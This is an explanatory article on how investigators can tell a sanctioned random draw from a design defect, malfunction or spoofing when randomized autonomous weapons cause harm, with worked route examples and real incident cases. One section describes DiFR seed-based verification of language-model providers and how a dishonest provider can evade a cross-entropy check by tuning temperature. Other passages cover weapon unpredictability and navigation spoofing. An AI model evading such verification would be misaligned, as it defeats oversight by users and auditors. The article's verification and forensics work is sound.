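# Distinguishing an unlucky random draw from a design defect in autonomous weapon incident investigations

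## Weapons that act at random by design, and four explanations for harm

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention ..." Engineers can build such a system to choose at random among several permitted actions, such as routes to a target, so that an enemy cannot predict what it will do. If the weapon then harms the wrong people, investigators must determine whether it took an action that officials had accepted knowing it carried a small risk, or whether the harm came from a broken part, a coding error, enemy interference, or a set of permitted actions that officials should never have accepted.

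Whether the harm came from an unlucky draw or a design defect determines what should happen to the other weapons of the same type. If a sound random process produced a bad outcome, there is nothing to repair, but a defect in the shared design puts the same hazard into every unit. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, contrasted this with human error because thousands of soldiers will hardly ever make exactly the same mistake in the same way, but thousands of identical machines can. No known public inquiry has examined a weapon with certified random behavior, so investigators have to take much of their method from comparable cases, such as airliner accidents and friendly-fire incidents.

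### Why a weapon would act at random

Scharre lists several ways an adversary can manipulate an autonomous system. Hacking requires access to the system, and spoofing requires sending it false data. "Behavioral hacking" requires neither, because the adversary only exploits behavior it can predict. His example is the alleged conduct of a London trader whom the US Justice Department indicted in 2015 for manipulating the market with high-frequency trading algorithms.

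A patrol is the simplest example of this weakness. Suppose a sentry robot passes a gate exactly every 20 minutes, and an intruder needs 15 minutes to get through. The intruder can start as soon as the robot has passed and always finish before it returns. If the robot returns sometimes after five minutes and sometimes after 40, no starting moment is safe, even though the average interval may be unchanged. *Markov Chains with Maximum Return Time Entropy for Robotic Surveillance* (2018) considers an intruder who watches the patroller before planning an attack. Its patrol follows a Markov chain, a random process in which the next step depends only on the present position, and maximizes the entropy, or uncertainty, of the time between visits to each place. Against a model of a rational intruder, this patrol did better than several other random patrols.

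So the choice of what to randomize matters. A more common design, which *Markov Chain-Based Stochastic Strategies for Robotic Surveillance* (2020) also covers, maximizes uncertainty about the sequence of places the robot visits. But an intruder at one gate cares much more about when the robot will return than about that sequence.

The same reasoning applies to an attack. If a munition always takes the shortest approach, the defender can put every gun there. If it instead picks its route at random, and no route has a probability above 0.40, a defender who can cover only one route will guess right at most 40 percent of the time, even knowing the probabilities. This protection depends on keeping the individual draw secret.

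Randomness can also enter at a lower level, in the steering. In *Optimal Unpredictable Control for Linear Systems* (2025), a vehicle's position and motion, x, change from one time step k to the next as x(k+1) = Ax(k) + B(u(k) + u_e(k)), where A and B are fixed matrices that describe the vehicle, u is the ordinary steering command and u_e is an added random term. The goal is to find the distribution of u_e that maximizes an observer's prediction error while the vehicle still performs its task.

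### What the public record contains

No authority appears to have publicly certified the random behavior of any fielded weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) discusses the best-known candidates for the label "autonomous weapon": the Israeli Harpy, which has hunted radar emitters since the early 1990s; the Russian V2U, a loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence reported in 2025; and the Turkish Kargu-2, whose maker disputes that it operated autonomously in Libya. The article mentions no random element in any of them.

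This silence is weak evidence, because a military that randomizes its attacks has an obvious reason not to advertise it. Pentagon officials also repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been reviewed under the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The 2023 definitions used here may no longer be current, because in June 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

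The 2023 text does contain a requirement that bears on random weapons, which is that testing must give sufficient confidence that a system will "function as anticipated" against adaptive adversaries. A weapon that chooses at random is designed so that nobody can anticipate its individual choices. Officials can anticipate only the set of possible actions and the probability of each. The *approved distribution* is that set of actions and probabilities, as the approvers accepted it before use.

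### Deliberate and incidental randomness

Many autonomous systems are hard to predict for a different reason. They contain learned models, which are programs that derive their behavior from examples. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) explain the process for a military readership in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*. Training adjusts the parameters of a mathematical function until it reproduces the examples well, and the developers then fix the parameters and deploy the model. The model tends to be accurate where the examples were dense, but it also returns answers where they were sparse, and those answers can be badly wrong.

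Small error rates add up over many classifications. In an example from visual inspection, a model classifies single images with 95 percent accuracy, but inspecting one large item can take 30 images. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error per item is 1 − 0.95^30, or 78.5 percent.

Stadelmann and his coauthors call such models stochastic, and from the user's point of view they are. But a fixed image classifier ordinarily makes no random draw in use, so it gives the same answer for the same image. Its answers vary because images differ in light, angle, dust and other conditions, and its errors look random because nobody knows beforehand which images will cause them. Language models usually do choose their words at random, but the probabilities come from training, and no official has accepted a stated frequency for each resulting action in the world. *Red Lines and Grey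 Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes the result as a "predictability problem," which can arise even when a system is functioning as designed. The problem may be distant for weapons in the strict sense, since there is no public evidence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, that the Pentagon uses a frontier AI model inside an autonomous weapon.

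Investigators need to treat designed randomness differently from classifier error. If officials approve a weapon that takes a certain route 5 percent of the time, they have permitted that rate, and investigators can check the weapon's behavior against it. A target classifier's 5 percent error rate on test images is a measurement that holds in the field only as far as field conditions resemble the test, and no one has authorized the individual errors. The same weapon may well choose its route at random and then rely on a learned classifier to recognize the target. If it flies a permitted route and mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, officials approved the random choice of route but not the mistake.

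### Control improvisation

Approving random behavior requires a way to specify which randomness is permitted. *Control Improvisation* (Fremont, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) develops a computer science framework for this, also called control improvisation, from earlier work on jazz. The goal was a program that would vary a melody, follow the rules of the style, stay recognizably close to the original and play something different each time. Similarly, a patrolling robot must avoid obstacles, keep roughly to its assigned route and remain hard to predict.

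The formal problem concerns sequences, which may be notes, moves or turns. Call the set of permitted sequences I, and call A the part of I that also has some preferred property. The program must then satisfy three conditions:

- The *hard constraint* is a rule that every permitted action must satisfy: P(sequence is in I) = 1.
- The *soft constraint* is a rule that must hold with at least a stated probability: P(sequence is in A) ≥ 1 − ε.
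- The *randomness constraint* puts a ceiling ρ on any one behavior: P(w) ≤ ρ for every sequence w in I.

The original definition also allows a lower bound on each probability, which is useful in software testing, where engineers want every case to have a chance of occurring.

The conditions can conflict, and counting sequences shows when. If no sequence may have a probability above ρ, there must be at least 1/ρ permitted sequences for the probabilities to add up to one. By the same argument, the preferred set A must contain at least (1 − ε)/ρ sequences. Fremont and his coauthors illustrate this with strings of three binary digits that never have two 1s in a row. There are five such strings, and three of them have the preferred property of differing from 001 in at most one digit. Suppose a designer insists on the preferred strings every time and sets the ceiling at 1/4. The probabilities of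 the three strings then add up to at most 3/4, so no such program exists. The designer can fix this by raising the ceiling to 1/3 or by accepting a non-preferred string a quarter of the time.

An inquiry has to treat breaches of the hard and soft constraints very differently. If a weapon breaks a hard constraint even once, something is wrong, either in the machine or in the assumptions behind the guarantee. Fremont et al. stress that a soft constraint limits the distribution from which the program draws, not the individual result, so no single action can break it. An undesirable act may be one of the exceptions the approvers allowed, and investigators need a record of many acts to show that the exceptions happen too often.

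In *Reactive Control Improvisation*, Fremont and Seshia (2018) extended the method to systems that must respond to an opponent. Their example is a surveillance drone on a seven-by-seven grid. It must visit four marked locations within 30 moves without colliding with a second, possibly hostile drone. Older methods can produce a controller that always succeeds, but it may take the same route every time the opponent behaves the same way. Fremont and Seshia therefore limit how often the drone may follow any one route. With their illustrative limit of 1/5, the drone must have at least five ways of completing its task. Their soft constraint is that, with probability at least 3/4, the drone does not visit any marked location twice.

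The ceiling can be set far below 1/5. Fremont and Seshia had their algorithm find the lowest achievable ceiling, and the resulting controller reached 2.2 × 10⁻¹², which implies at least about 450 billion possible courses of events. They ran the controller with real autopilot software on a simulated drone, so the example demonstrates the mathematics but was not a field trial.

The guarantee covers every strategy that the second drone might adopt, but Fremont and Seshia assume that this drone cannot enter five squares in the middle of the map. If a real opponent could enter them, a collision might follow even though the controller did exactly what its specification required. With a proof of this kind, the risk of error lies in the assumptions rather than the program, so an investigator has to check the assumptions.

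*Entropy-Guided Control Improvisation* (2021) treats randomness and performance as a natural trade-off. *Randomized Synthesis for Diversity and Cost Constraints with Control Improvisation* (Gittis, Vin and Fremont, 2022) gives designers a way to calculate that trade-off, for example how much longer the average patrol must take to make a particular aspect of the route sufficiently varied. Requiring variety in particular aspects fills a gap left by the plain ceiling, because a drone with billions of possible routes is still easy to ambush if all of them cross the same bridge.

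### Four explanations and two questions

When a weapon with an approved distribution harms the wrong people, there are four explanations to consider. A *faithful draw* is an action that the approved random process chose with the approved probabilities. A *malfunction* is a departure from the specification caused by a hardware fault or coding error. *Deception* is an enemy's manipulation of what the weapon senses or of its estimate of its own position, for example with counterfeit satellite-navigation signals, a form of spoofing. A *flawed specification* is an approved distribution that rests on a false assumption or permits actions it should have excluded.

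Official definitions make fewer distinctions. The Department of Defense directive defines a "failure" as a loss of intended functionality or an inability to perform "as intended or designed," and lists causes including malfunctions, coding errors, jamming, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, adopts the same definition from an earlier version of the directive and defines an accident as any failure with unintended and harmful results for humans. A harmful faithful draw fits these definitions poorly because the weapon performed as designed, although nobody intended the result. It fits better under the directive's separate term "unintended engagement," which covers force against people or things that commanders and operators did not mean to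 attack, whatever the cause.

The four explanations answer two different questions, so they are not all direct alternatives. The first question is whether the act was a faithful draw from the approved distribution. Malfunction and deception are the main reasons it might not be. The second is whether that distribution should have allowed the act, and if the specification was flawed, it should not have. Either answer to the first question can occur with either answer to the second.

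| | The distribution was sound | The specification was flawed |
|---|---|---|
| **The act was a faithful draw** | An accepted risk has come true | The weapon did what its approvers allowed, and they should not have allowed it |
| **The act was not a faithful draw** | A malfunction or deception caused the harm | A malfunction or deception caused this harm, and the specification remains dangerous |

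An inquiry that finds a faithful draw therefore still needs to examine the approval, because a weapon can work as approved even if the approval contained a serious mistake.

Some cases are harder to classify. A munition may draw its route correctly and then follow false navigation signals onto another one. Deception is the explanation in that case because the diverted flight caused the harm. If an enemy learns a weapon's habits and moves civilians onto its most likely route, no sensor has been manipulated. The approvers misjudged how dangerous that route was, which points to the specification. A learned classifier's errors also fall under specification if the approvers counted on a lower error rate than the classifier could achieve on that terrain.

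A design defect can fall under more than one of these explanations. In engineering, a *design defect* is a fault shared by every unit because it lies in the specification or the common code; the law has its own tests. A flawed specification is a design defect without a malfunction, since each weapon works as specified. A cracked circuit board in one weapon is normally a malfunction without a design defect. A coding error is both, because it makes every weapon that runs the program depart from the specification in the same way.

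### An example with five routes

An invented case puts numbers on these distinctions. Before each mission, a munition randomly selects one of five routes to its target. The approvers capped the probability of any one route at 0.40. They assumed that routes 1 to 4 carried no risk of wrongful harm and that a flight on route 5 carried a risk of 0.002. If the specification is flawed, the true risk on route 5 is 0.02, ten times as high, perhaps because people now live in an area the planners thought was empty.

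| Route | Approved probability | Assumed chance of wrongful harm per flight | True chance if the specification is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

The risk per mission is the probability of taking route 5 multiplied by the risk on that route. Under the approvers' assumption, this is 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 missions. With the higher figure, it is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

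The distribution gives up some unpredictability to lower the risk. If the munition chose all five routes equally often, a defender's best guess would succeed 20 percent of the time instead of 40. But the munition would then take Route 5 on a fifth of missions, and the assumed risk would rise to 1 in 2,500.

One flight on route 5 has now caused harm. The flight may have resulted from a faithful draw, whether the risk on the route was 0.002 or 0.02, because the munition picks route 5 with probability 0.05 regardless of who lives below. Alternatively, false navigation signals may have diverted the munition to route 5 after it drew route 2.

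Or the code may be wrong. A program can choose the route by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and comparing it with a list of cut-offs. A number below 0.40 selects route 1, 0.40 to 0.65 route 2, 0.65 to 0.85 route 3, 0.85 to 0.95 route 4, and anything higher route 5. If a programmer typed 0.90 in place of 0.95, every munition of this type would have a 1 in 10 chance of taking route 5 on each mission, instead of 1 in 20. The risk per mission would double to 1 in 5,000, even if the approvers had judged the route itself correctly.

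## The traces left by a random choice, a fault and an enemy deception

Suppose investigators recover the computer of the munition that flew route 5, and its log still holds the random number drawn before launch, 0.93. Under the approved cut-offs, a number between 0.85 and 0.95 selects route 4. The mistyped cut-off of 0.90 would explain the mismatch, because it makes 0.93 select route 5 in every unit. A hardware fault could also have altered a correct cut-off in this one unit. Alternatively, the munition may have selected route 4 and then followed false satellite signals, or planners may have withdrawn a route that morning, which can make route 5 the correct result for 0.93. These possibilities leave different traces, many of which do not survive an explosion.

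### Recomputing a random choice

Computers usually make random choices with a pseudorandom generator, which turns a starting number, the *seed*, into a long series of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same series, so an investigator who has the seed can repeat the draw. If the generator is strong enough, an enemy without the seed cannot predict the next number. Some systems take their numbers from physical noise in a circuit and have no seed, so the log must contain the drawn number itself.

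A seed is of little use to investigators without the exact software version, the number of draws the program had already made, the inputs to the choice and the list of options available at that moment.

Investigators can easily overlook the list of options. If planners had closed route 1, and the program divided its probability among the other four routes in proportion to their own, the probability of route 5 would rise from 0.05 to 0.05/0.60, or about 0.083, because those four routes had a combined probability of 0.60. The range for route 5 would then begin at about 0.917, so the number 0.93 would select it without any fault. Investigators who replayed the draw with all five routes would get route 4 and might report a malfunction that never happened. Investigators would still have to ask whether the approvers had accepted this adjustment, since it raised the probability of route 5 from the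 approved 5 percent to 8.3 percent.

It helps to run the replay twice, once with the weapon's own software and once with a separate program that engineers write directly from the approved specification. If investigators use only the weapon's software, the replay will repeat any coding error and the result will look like a match.

| Result from the weapon's own software | Result from a program written from the specification | Likely explanation for a flight on route 5 |
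|---|---|---|
| Route 5 | Route 5 | A faithful draw |
| Route 5 | Route 4 | A coding error, present in every unit with this software |
| Route 4 | Route 4 | A fault in this unit, a diversion in flight, or a wrong or incomplete log |

Even a double match does not prove that the program is correct. With the mistyped cut-off, numbers from 0.90 to 1.00 all lead to route 5, but the replay exposes the error only if the number is below 0.95, so it would miss the error in half of all flights on route 5. Investigators can catch the error by testing the program on numbers from the whole range. If the logged number was 0.97, they may find a design defect that did not cause the accident, because correct software would have chosen route 5 too.

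The replay also cannot show that the seed was random. Someone who wanted the munition to take route 5 could try seeds until one produced that route, which would take about 20 attempts on average. One protection is to give an independent office a cryptographic fingerprint of the seed before launch, a short code that anyone can compute from the seed but nobody can feasibly turn back into it. After an accident, the office can use the fingerprint to check that the logged seed is the original.

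How much a match should count in favor of a faithful draw depends on how often a faulty weapon would also have produced one.

### A shared-seed check on language models

Researchers have tested this kind of replay on language models. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, wanted customers to be able to check that a company really runs the model and settings it advertises. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It first gives every candidate token i a score, ℓ_i. A common sampling method then adds random noise g_i, which the computer derives from the seed, and picks the token with the highest total:

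chosen token = the i with the largest ℓ_i + T × g_i

T is the temperature, which controls how much the noise matters. The verifier runs the finished text through a trusted copy of the model with the same seed and finds the token this copy would have picked at each position. The DiFR score is zero if that token matches the one in the text, and otherwise it is the gap between the two tokens' totals.

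Computers that have not been tampered with can still produce different results from the same input, because they round numbers and may add them in a different order. In one test that Karvonen and colleagues cite, the same software processed the same input 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and produced 80 different outputs. When the provider and verifier shared a seed, more than 98 percent of their tokens matched. Where the tokens differed, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives.

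The experiments tested three open models, using about a million tokens for each configuration. Some configurations had harmless differences, such as the type of chip. Others contained a deliberate error, such as a wrong seed, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or a model compressed to 4-bit numbers. The method distinguished the compressed model from a correctly configured one almost perfectly within 300 tokens, but detecting subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000.

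Karvonen and colleagues ran a test that resembles the search for a coding error in a weapon. They simulated a bug that ignored the model's scores on 1 percent of tokens and picked at random among the leading candidates. When the verifier had to tolerate several kinds of hardware, the standard verification score could not reliably detect the mildest version of this bug in one of the models. A score that gave more weight to rare, large gaps worked much better.

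Karvonen and colleagues also compared the seed check with cross-entropy, a measure of how improbable the chosen tokens are on average under the reference model. Cross-entropy needs no seed, but a dishonest provider can defeat it by adjusting the temperature until the average looks right. When this was done, detection by cross-entropy fell almost to chance, while the seed check still worked. Similarly, a faulty munition might take route 5 on 5 percent of missions, as approved, but on missions where the draw had selected another route, and only a record of individual draws would reveal the fault.

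The 98 percent figure does not apply to weapons. In DiFR, a match at a single token is weak evidence, because more than 95 percent of tokens often match even when the configuration contains a minor error. The method becomes reliable by combining thousands of tokens, and it checks a batch of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens as a whole rather than each text separately. An inquiry into a munition's route may have only one choice to examine.

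A weapon's inputs are also harder to recover than a language model's. Someone verifying a language model's output has all the text the model received, but a weapon's later choices may depend on camera images and position estimates that nobody saved. Verifying those choices also requires the sampling code, the seed and the model's weights, which are the numbers fixed in training, and a military may refuse to give any of these to an outside inquiry.

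A route selector should, however, be easier to check than a language model in one respect. It only compares one number with four cut-offs, without billions of rounded operations, so engineers can make the result identical on every computer. A mismatch rate of 2 percent, which would be normal in DiFR, would therefore be alarming in a route selector. If a learned model calculates the probabilities, the check again needs some tolerance, because a rounding difference can move a cut-off past a random number very close to it.

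Someone also has to decide, preferably before an accident, how much difference is harmless. For one model in the DiFR experiments, a legitimate software package produced differences about as large as those from one of the deliberate errors. Karvonen and colleagues left that package out of their main baseline for the model, and they regard that choice as the user's.

### Traces of a malfunction

Weapons with onboard computers commonly test themselves when switched on, and may keep doing so during operation. A failed test shortly before launch is a good lead if the fault could have caused what happened. A sticking fin, for example, can push a munition off course but cannot change which route it randomly selects. A passed test is weaker evidence, because a fault may appear only in flight, under vibration or cold, and then disappear.

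Memory errors are of this kind. Computers store numbers as bits, and radiation or an electrical disturbance can flip one of them. Suppose the program stores the last cut-off as 95 percent, which is 1011111 in binary. If the third bit from the right flips, the result is 1011011, or 91. Route 5 now begins at 0.91 instead of 0.95, so a draw of 0.93 selects it.

Error-correcting memory normally repairs a single flipped bit, and many systems count the repairs, so a high count can point to a failing chip or a harsh environment. Simpler memory keeps no such record. Restarting the computer reloads the correct value, 95, from permanent storage and removes the fault. Investigators therefore want to copy the working memory before anyone turns the power off, but they cannot do this if the munition has exploded.

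Unused munitions of the same type can supply some of the missing evidence. Engineers can load several of them with the software, seed and inputs from the accident flight. If they all choose route 5, investigators should look for the cause in the shared code or data. If they all choose route 4, investigators should suspect the individual unit or something that happened after the draw. The comparison is less reliable if the units or test conditions differ from those of the accident flight. A software update after the accident can remove the error from every remaining munition, and a workbench test may not reproduce the temperature or vibration of the flight.

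*Towards AI Forensics* (Schneider and Breitinger, 2020) distinguishes access to the suspect system from access to a similar one, such as another drone of the same type, and warns that an identical model may be hard to obtain. Training a learned component often starts from random values and takes the examples in random order, and some hardware does not repeat its calculations exactly. An investigator who retrains the classifier on the same images may therefore get a model that makes different mistakes, so the military needs to keep an unaltered copy of every version it deploys.

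Schneider and Breitinger's main concern is deliberate tampering. In their fictitious example, an attacker changes a delivery drone's objective, uses it to drop an object on a person, and then resets it to hide the change. So if a computer works normally after a restart, it may have had a passing fault, or someone may have tampered with it and then restored it. Access records and fingerprints of the stored software can help distinguish the two causes, if they come from a system the suspect could not alter.

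Engineers may also test a faulty unit thoroughly and find nothing wrong, as happened with the unit that sent false data to the flight computers of Qantas Flight 72 in 2008. Investigators therefore need positive evidence that a draw was faithful, such as a replay that matches the approved specification, rather than just a failure to find a malfunction.

### Traces of deception

Satellite navigation depends on faint radio signals, which an enemy can drown out or imitate. Inertial navigation does not use radio signals, so false ones cannot affect it directly. It measures acceleration and rotation to calculate how far the vehicle has moved since its last known position, but its errors grow with time. A good aircraft system might drift by about one nautical mile (1.85 kilometers) in an hour, or roughly 300 meters in ten minutes. If the inertial and satellite positions differ by three kilometers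 after ten minutes, ordinary drift is a poor explanation. A small drone with cheap sensors can drift much faster, so drift would be a much more plausible explanation for the same difference.

Many vehicles combine navigation signals and inertial measurements into one estimate of position. If false signals drift slowly from the true position, the estimate can drift with them without a sudden jump. Investigators therefore need the raw inertial measurements as well as the combined estimate.

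The receiver's records help to separate jamming from spoofing. Jamming typically raises the noise level until the receiver loses the satellite signals. During spoofing, the receiver may continue to report a false position as valid. Signs of spoofing include unusually strong signals, signals of nearly equal strength from satellites in different parts of the sky, and a sudden jump in the receiver's clock. None of these is conclusive, since buildings can reflect signals and receivers can fail.

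Other receivers nearby offer an independent check. If ships, aircraft and telephones in the same area reported similar false positions at the same time, a fault in the munition's receiver is an unlikely explanation. If they all worked normally, the munition may have had a fault, or a directed signal may have reached it and missed them.

In the five-route example, spoofing would leave a recognizable combination of evidence. The log would contain a draw of 0.93 and the selection of route 4, and both replays would confirm them. The weapon's estimated position would stay on route 4 for the whole flight, but the wreckage would lie under route 5.

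An enemy can also deceive a camera. Schneider and Breitinger mention a sticker with a pattern that a drone could mistake for a place to drop a parcel. Evidence of this kind of deception may be at the scene, where investigators can look for decoys, painted panels or unusual patterns. If they have the camera images, they can run them through a frozen copy of the classifier and repeat the test with the suspicious object covered. If the error disappears, the object probably caused it.

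This does not prove that an enemy intended the error, because learned classifiers also misidentify ordinary objects. Identical patterns at several sites, or a dummy built in the shape of a military vehicle, would make intent much more likely. Radio identification can be similarly ambiguous. If an aircraft does not answer an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal, its transponder may have failed or an enemy may have jammed the exchange.

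### Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243

Navigation interference can be present in an incident without directly causing the harm, as in the loss of Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243. On December 25, 2024, the airliner was flying from Baku to Grozny, in the Russian republic of Chechnya, when it had an emergency near Grozny. It then crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau, Kazakhstan, killing 38 people.

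Kazakhstan's preliminary report, from February 2025, contained evidence of two different problems. The crew had reported losing satellite navigation near Grozny, and investigators found holes in the tail section and metal fragments that were not from the aircraft. Jamming or a receiver fault could have caused the loss of navigation, but neither could have made the holes. In October 2025, Russian President Vladimir Putin said that two Russian air-defense missiles had exploded near the aircraft.

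The Russian and Azerbaijani foreign ministries announced an agreement settling their dispute in April 2026. Петрова (2026) reported it in *Россия и Азербайджан договорились о компенсациях за крушение самолета AZAL*, whose title refers to compensation for the crash. According to daryo's short news summary, *Full Video of AZAL Plane Crash Released*, a 2026 statement attributed the crash to an unintentional action by Russia's defense system. A diplomatic settlement is weaker technical evidence than an investigator's analysis of flight data, but this explanation is consistent with the damage to the tail.

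The reported loss of navigation also differs from the trace left by spoofing. A crew that loses its satellite position knows that something is wrong, whereas successful spoofing supplies a false position that looks valid. To show spoofing on this flight, investigators would need evidence that a receiver had accepted false positions. To show that interference caused the deaths, they would have to connect it to the missile explosions, for example by establishing that the missile crew fired because the aircraft had left its expected path.

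An autonomous munition would usually leave investigators much less evidence than Flight 8243 did, which had crash-protected recorders, a crew in contact with controllers, and survivors. A munition may fly in radio silence and destroy its own computer on impact.

### What different investigators can reach

The same accident can look quite different to the manufacturer, the military that used the weapon and an outside inquiry. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) bases a general method for investigating AI systems on differences in what investigators can access. *White-box* access covers the model's weights, its training data and the process that produced it. *Grey-box* access covers records of the system in use, such as logs, instructions and configuration, but not the inside of the model. *Black-box* access covers only inputs, outputs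 and outward behavior.

One example is a financial firm whose AI assistant begins to steer clients toward a fraudulent product. The company that supplied the model can trace the behavior to corrupted training examples with high confidence. The firm can reconstruct what the assistant did but not why, so it has medium confidence about the cause. A regulator can demonstrate the harmful pattern from outside but cannot tell whether it came from the model or from what someone fed into it. By then, the supplier has updated the model, so the regulator cannot examine the original version.

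A weapon's manufacturer will often have close to white-box access, the armed force that launched it may have grey-box access, and the victims' government may begin with black-box access. Capture can change this, because an enemy who recovers an intact munition may get the weights and software without seeing the training data or approval records.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also set out an order of volatility, which ranks evidence by how quickly it disappears. Investigators should first collect the most short-lived evidence they can reach, even if more durable evidence would be more informative. Dehghantanha and Homayoun wrote their nine layers for commercial AI systems, and the right-hand column below adapts them to an autonomous munition.

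| Layer, from most to least volatile | Possible equivalent in a munition |
|---|---|
| 1. Memory of the AI processor | Intermediate calculations of the target classifier |
| 2. The full input assembled for the model | The camera image and sensor readings behind a choice |
| 3. Network traffic and commands in transit | Steering commands and any radio messages |
| 4. The host computer's working memory | Current cut-offs and estimated position |
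| 5. Operating logs | The seed, the options and the route selected |
| 6. Stores of reference material | Maps and terrain images |
| 7. Records of earlier actions | Logs of previous flights or of other munitions in the group |
| 8. Model weights | The classifier's fixed parameters |
| 9. Training data and history | Training images and development records |

Impact normally destroys the first four layers unless the munition copies them to protected storage or transmits them. The last two may survive at the manufacturer but be inaccessible to the people who need them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this an inversion, because the party harmed first often has the least access to the evidence that could best explain the harm.

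Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but the Act does not apply to systems that serve exclusively military purposes. What a munition logs therefore depends on what the military ordered.

Among the possible causes, Dehghantanha and Homayoun include the null hypothesis that a faithfully working model caused the harm without any attack. Investigators keep this explanation in view unless the evidence counts against it, which guards against assuming that every harmful act by an AI system has a hidden enemy or a broken part behind it.

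For a weapon that chooses at random, this null hypothesis covers both a sound distribution and a flawed specification, and evidence from the machine can look identical in the two cases. Failing to find another cause also does not prove the null hypothesis. If the explosion destroyed the receiver, for example, investigators will find no trace of spoofing whether or not it took place.

The method has not yet been tried on a collection of real investigations, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe it as a "first scaffold, not a validated standard." A recent attack in Ukraine gives an idea of how it would apply to a weapon.

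### The Zaporizhzhia drone strike

On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Kramer (2026) reported in the *New York Times* article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that the drone had hit a wall while trying to reach the station. Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators concluded that it had been selecting its own target. No published account mentions a random element, so the strike is a case of disputed machine targeting, and there is no known approved probability distribution to compare it with.

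Several findings suggested that the drones were autonomous. They had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's report, the drone that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators also found Jetson Orin modules, small computers made by the US company Nvidia that can run image-recognition software. They said the module from the attack was not encrypted, so they could view the terrain images it stored for navigation and examine code that showed what kinds of targets the drone could recognize.

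These findings differ in strength. The lack of an antenna is good evidence that nobody was piloting the drone by radio, but some drones receive their commands through a fiber-optic cable, and others fly to preset coordinates. The Nvidia module shows that the drone could have processed images on board, but not how much it decided alone, since earlier drones used AI only for the last part of an attack, after a human had picked the target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Ukrainian intelligence found the same module in a Russian cruise missile. The code is therefore the most important evidence for autonomous target selection, but the public has only the Ukrainian account of what it contained.

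Outside sources have confirmed only part of this account. Reporters saw the wreckage of two drones that had failed to explode and photographed the modules inside, and Nvidia confirmed that the pictures showed a Jetson Orin. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Ukrainian investigators say they examined that wreckage. The unexploded drones may well have been of the same design, but evidence from them cannot establish what the lethal drone did in its last seconds.

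The investigators inferred that human operators had sent the drone to this gas station and left it to choose the exact point of impact, "most likely propane tanks," in Kramer's words. They based this on the target types in the code and on the location. Local air-defense officials also said that Russia had been aiming such drones at pumps and tanks at gas stations. The Insider's summary treats the tanks as the intended target and attributes the explosion to the drone's failure to get around a building.

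On this account, the drone missed. It had recognized a tank, or was still looking for one, when it hit a wall. The cause could have been poor obstacle avoidance, an outdated terrain image, wind or damage from air defenses. A misclassification could also have caused the crash, if the software mistook part of the building for a tank and steered at it. Or the drone may have struck an object it had correctly recognized as a permitted target, or its operators may have wanted to hit the building. The published evidence fits a miss more naturally, but in every case the debris would contain the same module and list of targets, and no antennas.

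The list of target types shows what the classifier could detect, and perhaps what its developers wanted it to attack, but not what it identified in the scene in front of it on July 6. To establish that, investigators would need the last camera images, the classifier's output for each of them and the steering commands. If the software had marked a real tank and the drone hit the wall while turning toward it, they could call the crash a miss. If the software had labeled the wall itself "propane tank," that would show a misclassification.

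Drones that fly without contact under jamming can still save images on board, and some have come down intact. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, therefore goes too far in arguing that it becomes impossible to verify what such drones saw or targeted, even afterwards. The claim does hold for a drone that saves nothing or destroys its storage, because investigators cannot recover the images from the debris.

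He also observes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim." Kramer's report suggests they also picked the gas station. That choice matters whichever technical explanation is correct. A drone that flew perfectly and struck a propane tank could also have killed people at the station, so a finding that the drone missed would not make the decision to send it there any safer.

Investigators could still test the classifier recovered from the intact drones by showing it images of the approach to the station, taken in similar light, to see whether it tends to mistake the building for a tank. Repeated errors would make a misclassification more plausible, and consistent recognition of the real tanks would favor a miss. Neither result would replace images from the flight itself, and the published accounts mention stored terrain images and target types but no camera image from the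 drone's final approach.

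## Weighing the explanations for a single incident

The approvers put route 5 on the list so that munitions would sometimes take it, and they gave it a probability of 5 percent. The munition flew that route and caused harm. The low probability alone is not a sign of a fault, because a munition that works correctly takes route 5 on about one mission in 20. Over 100 missions, the chance of at least one such flight is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 percent.

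An outcome's low probability is not enough to show a fault. Fremont and Seshia's simulated drone had at least about 450 billion possible courses of events, and whichever one occurred was extremely improbable beforehand, so judging by low probability alone would mean finding a fault in every flight.

A theory is wrong if something it rules out happens, but Sober argues in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* that an observation can be very improbable under a hypothesis without making the hypothesis improbable. Evidence only favors one hypothesis over another, so investigators also need to know how often a malfunction or deception would have led to route 5. If malfunctions led there only 1 percent of the time, the flight would favor a faithful draw over a malfunction, even though a faithful draw leads there only 5 percent of the time.

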